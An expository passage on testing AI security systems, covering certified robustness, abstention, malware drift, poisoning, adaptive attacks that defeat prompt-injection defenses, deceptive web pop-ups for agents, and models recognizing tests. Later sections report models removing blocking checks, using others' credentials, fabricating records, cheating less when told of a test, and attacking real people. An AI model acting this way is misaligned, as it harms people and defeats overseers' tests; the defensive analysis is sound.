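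Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for a simple procedure. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

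R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap too much for the classifier's most common answer to change. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier is linear, which is why, with two classes, R equals the distance to the nearest error that Ford and colleagues calculated for linear models. The proof uses only the probabilities of the classifier's answers on noisy copies, so it applies to networks of any size. In practice the system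 has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

Noise also destroys detail, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the method classified 67% of pictures correctly and could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, but the method could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 3 for 12% of pictures.

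These radii are tiny compared with the change the Marines made to the image. A change of size 1 can turn one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. Suppose a box covers just 1% of a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels and changes each of the roughly 1,500 values there by 0.3. That change has size 0.3 × √1,500, or about 11.6, which is ten times the radius in the example, and an intruder has no reason to stay within that limit.

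The certificate also covers wrong answers. If the system labels 99% of the noisy copies of a box picture "no person", the same formula guarantees that small changes to the pixels won't make it detect the Marine.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs and declining to decide

If a detector could recognise that a moving box was unlike anything in its training data, it could flag the box for a soldier to check without having to identify it.

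The simplest way to do this is a confidence threshold. The system abstains unless its top class gets, say, at least 90% confidence. But networks can be very confident about inputs far from their training data, so a threshold misses many of the cases that matter most.

*Conformal* methods instead compare each new input with known examples. Suppose a detector calls an app harmless. A conformal check measures how strange the app looks next to other harmless apps, then calculates

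p = (number of known harmless apps at least as strange) / (number of known harmless apps)

A malware detector can measure how unusual a new app is by calculating p, the share of known apps that are at least as strange. If only eight of 1,000 known apps are, p is 0.008, and the system can quarantine the new app instead of trusting the verdict. Transcend introduced this approach to malware detection in 2017. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presented a faster successor, Transcendent. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites both as examples of the approach.

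Barbero and colleagues trained a detector on one year of Android apps and tested it on the next four. When it classified every app, its F1 score averaged 0.48. On the apps that one version of Transcendent accepted, the average was 0.83, and it stayed above 0.8 for the first two years. Plain confidence thresholds raised the average only from 0.46 to 0.53. The detector would have missed all the malware that this version of Transcendent rejected, so rejecting it lost no correct detections. But the higher scores exclude the rejected apps, and the benefit to users depends on what happens to those apps next.

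Conformal methods can also offer a formal guarantee if the known examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If 999 known harmless apps and one new harmless app meet this condition and are ranked by strangeness, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places. It has a 5% chance of being among the 50 strangest, so a system that quarantines those will wrongly stop about 5% of harmless apps. The guarantee limits how often the system rejects familiar inputs, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones.

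An adversary breaks exchangeability by choosing the new example. Malware authors can add harmless material until their program looks like a typical harmless app and gets a high p-value. Barbero and colleagues accept that this makes ordinary conformal prediction unsuitable for malware. Transcendent uses the same calculation to warn that exchangeability has failed, without claiming conformal prediction's guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where an attack defeats the guarantee by exploiting a model's tendency to conform to others.

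Defenders can partly restore the guarantee by using attacked examples for the comparison. In Qian and Xing (2025), *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, a system that aims to include the right label 90% of the time does so 87% to 93% of the time over a range of attack strengths, given suitable attacked examples. Using more strongly attacked examples moves the range of attack strengths upward but doesn't widen it, so the defender still has to guess roughly how strong the real attack will be. Other methods, such as those in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), calculate how far an attack could have moved an input's score and allow for it, which again requires a limit on how much the attack can change the input.

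#### Why no detector of unfamiliar inputs works everywhere

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, proved that no method can succeed in general without such assumptions. A method succeeds if, as the training data grow, its error approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

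The example of a box shows why this is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose the training data include a few empty boxes blowing across the traffic circle, labelled "no person". The best rule is to accept boxes as familiar if most boxes in deployment are also empty, but to flag them if most have a Marine inside. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method can learn from them which rule to use.

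Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be provably impossible even when they never look the same as familiar ones. For the standard type of network that Fang and colleagues analyze, it is possible in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of success, which turns several, but not all, of the negative results into positive ones.

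Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is possible under certain conditions, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style from familiar ones. But a detector's builders have to assume something about the inputs they haven't seen, and an adversary who learns that assumption can try to violate it.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), attackers had to evade both a malware classifier and a check for unfamiliar files. Analysts inspected the 500 most unfamiliar files in a month's collection of 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps, so disguised malware had to look both harmless and familiar. Large changes to the malware fooled the classifier almost every time. But with one check, CADE, making them even larger could lower the overall success rate, because the extreme values made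 the file stand out. The check forced attackers to be more careful but did not stop the attacks.

#### What happens to the cases a system declines

When a system abstains, something else must decide what to do with the file. Letting all doubtful files through means an attacker only has to make malware look unfamiliar, while blocking them all causes a false alarm whenever a harmless file looks unfamiliar. Barbero and colleagues suggest a graded response, such as asking the owner of a doubtful account to pass a simple test to show they are human.

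Human review is often the best defence when there are few cases. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that analysts could label 80 a day. But an attacker could flood the queue. If he uploads 1,000 strange but harmless apps and one piece of malware, and the analysts pick 80 at random, they have an 8% chance of examining the malware that day.

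### Updating after deployment

Once analysts have examined the doubtful cases, builders can train the detector on them. According to *Trident* (2026), the main remedy for concept drift in malware detection is to have experts periodically label new samples, often chosen because they look unfamiliar, and then retrain the detector. *DRMD* (2025) describes modern malware systems that combine monthly labeling with abstention. A rising share of rejected files can also indicate that the detector is getting out of date.

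McFadden and colleagues found that updates can restore a good deal of lost accuracy, although careless ones also weakened earlier hardening. The main difficulty is delay. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that correct labels for malware usually arrive late. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for drift in the files themselves, without waiting to see how many the detector misclassified.

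Attackers can use the delay. *Trident* cites evidence that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The finished program then evades detection until somebody obtains a sample, labels it and retrains the detector.

Attackers can also influence what the detector learns. Yang and colleagues let an attacker submit correctly labeled harmless apps that contained a hidden pattern. Adding the pattern to Android malware fooled the classifier 72% of the time before retraining and 88% of the time after retraining on 4,000 of the attacker's apps. The test favored the attacker, because every new training example came from them.

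*Test-time adaptation* goes further by letting the model adjust itself to live inputs without labels or human involvement, for example by making its answers to the latest batch more confident. This can help when a camera lens gets dirty or the weather changes. But the model then learns from every input it receives, including those from attackers.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit test-time adaptation. For example, a cloud service might monitor security cameras for many customers and adapt its model to their footage in shared batches. An attacker who is also a customer could upload slightly altered pictures, so that the model, as it adapts to the batch, learns to give an answer the attacker chose, such as "no person", whenever a particular pattern appears. An accomplice wearing that pattern could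 then walk past another customer's camera undetected.

In the experiments, the attacker knew the model's original weights, for example because the model was public, but did not know how the service adapted it or what other customers had sent. The attack produced the chosen answer for about 90% of the inputs with the pattern. Earlier attacks had pushed whole classes toward one answer, so an operator could notice the unusual number of identical outputs. Nguyen and Nguyen trained their attack to keep the other answers close to normal, so the usual statistics showed little sign of it.

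The experiments used standard image collections, not a live service, and the attacker's pictures had to be in the same batch as the victim's. A service could avoid this particular attack by adapting a separate copy of the model for each customer. It could also keep the model fixed between updates that people have checked, but the model would then adapt more slowly.

### Checks outside the model

The Marines won by touching the robot. A fixed rule that sounded the alarm whenever anything came within two meters would have caught all eight, because it doesn't have to recognize a person. It would also raise false alarms for stray dogs, and it would miss an enemy who shot at the robot from farther away.

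Other outside measures limit the damage instead of catching the error. An AI agent without permission to make payments can't pay a thief's invoice, even if a hidden instruction fools it. But an attacker can still exploit whatever the agent is allowed to do, such as reading private files.

A second detector or a human check helps only if it fails on different inputs. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of intruders, and an alarm from either one is enough. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10%, or 1%, of intruders. If they miss the same people, both still miss 10%, and the second detector has added nothing. In between, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

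0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

which gives 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. The false alarms add up either way. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless visitors, the pair will flag up to 2%.

Two cameras with different software may look independent in tests with ordinary visitors, yet both miss a person hidden in a cardboard box. A pressure sensor in the ground would complement a camera better, because hiding inside a box or behind a fir tree doesn't reduce a Marine's weight. Even then, a joint miss rate of 1% in testing won't hold against someone who finds a way to beat both detectors.

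Yang and colleagues found some evidence from malware that a check for unfamiliar inputs is easier to evade when it shares features with the classifier it protects. They tested two versions of Transcendent as the check on Windows files. One used the malware classifier's own internal features, and the other used a separate network trained to keep harmful and harmless files far apart. Attacks beat both the classifier and the check much more often with the first version, where a change that made malware look harmless to the classifier also made it look familiar to the check.

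Separate checks can also fail together when they receive the same false information. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that predicts a diabetic patient's blood sugar and recommends an insulin dose. An attacker alters the sensor reading on its way to the patient's phone. A separate anomaly detector screens the reading before the system uses it, and the patient can reject the recommended dose. The researchers found that training the detector only on data from patients whose predictions were harder to manipulate increased its recall by 16.2% on average when attackers had no access to the prediction model's internals, and by 3.9% when they did.

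Those gains assume that the attacker doesn't know about the anomaly detector and doesn't try to fool it. Elnawawy and colleagues also note that a false but medically plausible reading may seem reasonable to a patient, especially one in a hurry. The prediction model, the detector and the patient would then all rely on the same false number. A finger-prick test would be a more independent check, as long as the attacker couldn't alter that result too.

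### Matching the defense to the adversary

Randomized smoothing would have been almost useless against the Marines, who could change their appearance as much as they liked, but a proximity alarm or a soldier watching the video would probably have been enough. Smoothing and adversarial training are much better suited to an attacker who has a copy of the model and must keep a picture looking nearly the same. A malware author can make large changes and test them in advance, so defenders need updates and checks that the author can't test against.

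| Defense | Adversary it suits best | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wider data | Has no special knowledge and tries fairly common tricks | Tricks that nobody recorded |
| Adversarial training | May know the model fully but uses familiar kinds of change | New kinds of change, or larger ones |
| Randomized smoothing | May know the model fully but can make only tiny changes | Any change beyond the radius, and answers that were already wrong |
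| Abstention | Can't avoid looking unusual, or doesn't know about the check | Attacks that look ordinary, and floods of doubtful cases |
| Updates with checked labels | Changes methods more slowly than defenders retrain | The first use of a new method, and poisoned samples |
| Outside checks | Can fool the model but not a separate sensor, rule or person | Inputs that fool both, and harm within the system's permissions |

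## How much does a good test result prove?

Builders will test whichever defense they choose, and buyers will usually see the result as a score. A good score alone does not prove that failures are rare, that people can trust the system's alarms, that the system can withstand attacks, or that it will behave in use as it did in the test.

### When a test finds no failures

A detector that gets through 300 trials without a failure could still fail almost 1% of the time. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the trials can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

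(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A two-sided interval uses 3.7 instead. Hoeffding's bound, which has to work for any measured error, would only put the rate below about 8% after the same 300 trials.

To show a failure rate below one in 100,000, testers need 300,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to about 474,000. That many trials may be practical for software, but to measure how often a scanner misses weapons, somebody has to carry a weapon through it each time. At one trial a minute, day and night, 300,000 trials would take about 208 days.

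Even a properly run test will sometimes pass a bad detector. Of 100 detectors that each fail 1% of the time, about five would get through 300 trials without a failure, and their builders would advertise a perfect score.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Let s be the share of real cases that are of a kind the trials left out. The trials provide no evidence about those cases, so the system might fail on all of them, and the ceiling on its overall failure rate is

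(1 − s) × 3/n + s

With 300,000 clean trials and s = 1%, the ceiling is 1.001%. Nearly all of it comes from the untested cases, so another million trials of the same kind would hardly lower it. An adversary who knows which cases are untested can also push s toward 100%, as the Marines did with their box and fir tree.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. The company therefore gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, and lets them change the task and try again after each response. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. This search can find failures that random sampling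 would miss, but it can't measure how common they are, because the agents choose their cases deliberately. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply if the search finds nothing.

### When an accurate detector raises an alarm

Imagine a scanner that detects 99% of weapons and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless people, at an entrance where one person in a million carries a weapon. In a million scans, it will raise 0.99 true alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the *base rate*, meaning the share of people who carry a weapon, then

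share of alarms that are correct = d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

which is about 0.1% here.

A scanner that is right about 999 of every 1,000 people is 99.9% accurate. But when threats are rare, a scanner that never raises an alarm can be more accurate. If one person in a million poses a threat, it is right about the other 999,999.

A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a scanner that never missed a weapon would raise only one true alarm per million scans. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. To demonstrate a rate that low, testers would need to run about three million harmless scans without a false alarm, according to the rule of three.

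Adding a second check is usually easier. If a second scanner with the same error rates rechecked everyone the first one flagged, and its errors were independent of the first one's, there would be about one false alarm for each true one. A scanner of the same type would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so a guard who opens the bag is a better check. However, a guard who has opened 1,000 harmless bags may not search the next one carefully.

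As with the phishing filter, the reliability of the scanner's alarms depends on where it is used. At an entrance where one visitor in 1,000 carries a weapon, about half of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

An alarm is still useful evidence. At the first entrance, it raises the chance that someone is armed from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That may be a good reason to look in a bag, but not to send armed police.

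### When a defense stops the known attacks

Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing versions of a system and for noticing when an old fault returns. But the people who built the defense have often seen the same or similar attacks, and a real attacker whose old attacks fail will try something else. A harder test uses *adaptive attacks*, which are designed or tuned to beat the particular defense being tested.

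*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defense. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The attacks came from four families, all of which try an attack, score the result and use the most promising attempts to write new ones. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which words to change. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them against only one defense. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model writes prompts and trains on the scores they receive. In search attacks, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from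 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense, so the success rates don't rank the defenses fairly.

Three of the defenses change only the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a prompt optimized to block jailbreaks, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

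Three other defenses, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, train the model on attacks. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised this to 96%. Attacks found with reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case. Four more defenses screen text for attacks, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

MELON, one of the two defenses that rely on a secret, was easier to defeat when the attacker had a description of it. MELON runs the agent twice, first on the user's task and then with a request to summarize the outside material instead. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing a hidden instruction. Without information about how MELON works, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time against one model. After the researchers supplied a full description, the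 attack generated instructions that told the agent to ignore them when summarizing, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The 1% figure comes from only one of the four models that the researchers paired with these defenses. The table gives AgentDojo results for two of the others. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defense in place.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
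|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

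GPT-5 Mini scored perfectly on the static test with no defense, yet the search attack succeeded against it three times out of four. Anyone who added a defense and ran only the static test would have credited the defense with a score the model had already achieved without it.

Some of the defenses seem to have helped. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 80 test cases and results varied widely between runs of the search, but it is probably too large to be chance alone. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger search would beat GPT-5 Mini too, though they didn't run one. PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

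On the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the automatic search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try each combination and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search. Still, a developer who ran only the automatic attack would have wrongly concluded that nearly a third of these combinations were safe.

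Automatic scoring can mislead testers as well. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it, which revealed little about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand. They also argue that no experiment can prove a defense robust, and that the most testers can show is that they tried hard to break it and failed.

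#### Is an attacker with unlimited resources realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and their tests often gave the attacker details of the defense. Most real attackers have less of both, so a defense that makes attacks slower or more expensive could prevent a lot of harm even if it can still be broken. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* counts this kind of change as progress. Finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, took the institute's testers minutes in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

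The competition results partly support this objection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about six attempts for an even chance of succeeding without a defense and about 170 against MELON. But other defenses brought no such benefit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, perhaps because the participants differed or had learned from earlier challenges.

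Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a test measures the defense instead of the attacker's limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption. But they don't think a defense is secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. They also grant that filters have some value against unsophisticated attackers.

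Both sides have a point, but they are judging different claims. A defense that a day of computing can defeat is not robust, but it may still be worth having, depending on what an attacker gains from a success and whether the same attack can work again. Several hours of work is a serious obstacle to someone who wants one forbidden answer, but a small one to someone who can publish a universal jailbreak for thousands of others to use. The attackers in these experiments also needed far less than unlimited resources. When the search succeeded, its first success came after a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense.

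The study left out one promising group of defenses, in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. Hidden instructions then can't add an action to the plan, so most of the attacks would have been certain to fail. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the setup guide in a folder.

#### New attacks on web agents

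*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of using a new one. The study tested agents that browse websites for a user. Its attack pages showed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in or to confirm that the visitor is human. The pop-up's button led to a fake login page, a malicious permission request or a harmful download, but its destination didn't appear on the screen. Older test pages had stated the malicious task openly.

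The table shows how often attacks on one type of agent achieved their final aim. WARD looks for malicious pages, SnapGuard examines screenshots, and DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task.

| Defense | Older pages | New pages, not adapted | New pages, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35% | 89% | not tested |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70% | 74% |

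All three defenses were perfect on the older pages. WARD and DeAction then failed mainly because the new pop-ups looked harmless, and adapting the attack added only four or five percentage points. A larger static test that included such pop-ups would have revealed their weakness, as new prompts did for the guardrail models. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms, by contrast, came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which plain borders around the new pages happened to trigger. The adaptive attack, which received SnapGuard's measurements and could change the page's background, usually needed no more than ten rounds to find a version that passed.

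Across all the defenses, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. The agent and the model that improved the attacks each had only 8 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to the strongest commercial agents. However, pages that had worked against this agent also worked, unchanged, against two others between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their own attack pages, and the success rate of the unadapted attacks fell to 0%. But the retrained detector also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1%. If one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 766 false alarms for each true one. They report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so the 0% covers only attacks that were not adapted to it.

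### When a model can recognize the test

A scanner responds to a test weapon as it would to a real one of the same kind, but a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented two versions of the company's most capable model. Help Net Security reports that both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic said this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. According to a longer statement in Denar's Macedonian-language report *Anthropic шокираше*, the company expects the problem to grow as models improve.

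A test is meant to represent the conditions a model will face in deployment. If the model can tell the two apart, they differ in some way, however realistic the test looks to a person. OpenAI mentions possible clues such as made-up data, tools that return inconsistent answers, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A recognizable test therefore involves distribution shift, and it can mislead in the same way as six days of recordings of walking Marines. Here, however, the feature that separates the test from real use may itself change how the model behaves.

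The size of the error depends on how often the model takes a situation for a test, and how much that changes its behavior. Let a be the share of cases that it treats as a test, f₁ its failure rate in those cases and f₂ its failure rate in the others. Its overall failure rate is

a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Suppose the model fails on 1% of the cases it classifies as likely tests and 10% of the rest. If it classifies 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones as likely tests, its failure rate is 2.8% in the test and 9.1% in use. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely.

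#### Does suspicion make models behave better?

In one small experiment, a model cheated less when told that its task was a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the start of the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Since only the added line changed, this is fairly direct evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about the test caused the improvement. But the experiment covered one task and took only a couple of days, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

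OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a different setting. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings while working. They compared the results with similar situations in records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. Their written reasoning included mentions of being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

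The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it respected the warning only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a planted instruction. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so whatever led a model to guess wrong might also have made the case harder. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately.

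Such a test can still help compare models, even if it gives the wrong failure rate. OpenAI says the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only six models.

#### How common is the problem?

Developers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but the model may also recognize tests without saying so. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of its small model Haiku 4.5 and explained why in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The tests put the model in extreme scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic assumed that it also recognized the tests when it didn't say so. The company didn't trust the results to show how the model would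 act in a real situation of that kind.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices changed. Without knowing whether the model became more or less careful, a reader can't correct the test results.

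Awareness of testing may have only a small effect on how some models behave. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of its Sonnet 5 model largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behavior. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

A model is less likely to recognize a test built from real material, but it may still do so. OpenAI replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. When the new model takes an action, a second model has to simulate the result, and an inconsistency in that result can reveal the test.

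A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real, since it may wrongly believe the same thing when deployed.

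## What should be tested before an AI system is relied on for security?

Suppose a warehouse owner wants to replace the night patrol with a camera that detects people approaching the fence. The maker reports that it catches 99% of intruders. The test behind that figure may have been honest, but it was probably done at other fences, with people who weren't trying to get past the camera. The owner would learn much more from nine steps, especially by deciding in advance which results would stop the purchase.

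| Step | Question | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the job and the conditions of use | What must the camera detect, where and when? | Nobody can say which error rates would be too high |
| 2. Write the threat model | Who wants to get in, and what do they know and have? | The plan leaves out something that likely intruders can easily do |
| 3. Test on later dates and in other places | Does the camera work outside its training data? | Misses or false alarms exceed the agreed limits |
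| 4. Let outsiders invent situations | What did the builders fail to imagine? | A simple trick keeps working, and nothing else on the site would catch it |
| 5. Pay skilled attackers | What does it cost to beat the camera? | Less than the likely intruders can spend |
| 6. Test people and procedures | Does an alarm lead to the right response? | Guards ignore true alarms or act on canceled ones |
| 7. Rehearse failure and abstention | What happens when the camera stops working or can't decide? | The fence goes unwatched and nobody notices |
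| 8. Run it alongside the patrol | Does it improve on what the site already has? | It catches nobody the patrol misses, or swamps the guards with alarms |
| 9. Fix the triggers for a retest | When do the results expire? | Nobody has the duty or the budget to repeat the tests |

### The job and the adversary

The requirement "detect intruders" is too vague to test. A testable version might require the camera to detect more than 95% of people who come within 20 meters of the fence at night, with no more than one false alarm a night on average. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on military testing from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends turning broad principles into figures that testers can check. It also recommends involving users early, because a system that scores well on technical tests may still perform poorly in the field. The warehouse guards,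 for instance, might know that a cleaner crosses the yard at 4 a.m.

The threat model might describe thieves who can watch the site for a week, spend $1,000 and wear or carry anything, but who cannot access the camera's software. Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for NIST is a good checklist for this step because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The owner needs a reason to leave attacks on the software out of the tests. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, finds that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, and that the usual protections on military systems would make these attacks impractical. But intruders can use camouflage without that access, and an attack developed on one model may work on another. The study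 also describes ordinary hacking as the most likely way to corrupt an AI system, so if the camera is on the internet, that connection needs testing too.

### Conditions and tricks the builders didn't cover

The owner should first test the camera on footage that is newer than its training data and comes from different sites. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model trained without data from freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. An owner who buys in June therefore has to find winter footage, or treat winter as untested and keep the patrol until spring.

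Next, people who did not help build the camera should get a day at the fence, a pile of props and a small prize for reaching it undetected, much as the Marines did. They should record the attempts that failed as well as those that worked, so that others can see which ideas have already been tried. Suppose the owner had listed five approaches: walking, running, crouching, crawling and carrying a ladder. The outsiders might bring the total to eight by adding rolling, hiding under a box and walking behind an open umbrella.

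A single attempt is weak evidence of how often a trick works, so each of the eight needs its own series of trials. If the camera misses 5% of people who approach in a certain way, the chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So 59 trials without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5%. Testing all eight takes 472 trials, or about 39 hours at five minutes each.

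Spreading 59 trials over all eight ways would require much less testing, but each way would get only about seven trials, and seven trials without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of 35%.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing face and fingerprint systems against fakes, gives an example of how an average detection rate can mislead. Two systems are each tested against ten kinds of fake. The first detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it averages 90%. The second detects 85% of each kind. For security, the first is worse, because an attacker who learns that it misses the tenth kind can get in every time. It would be better only if something else kept attackers from using that kind.

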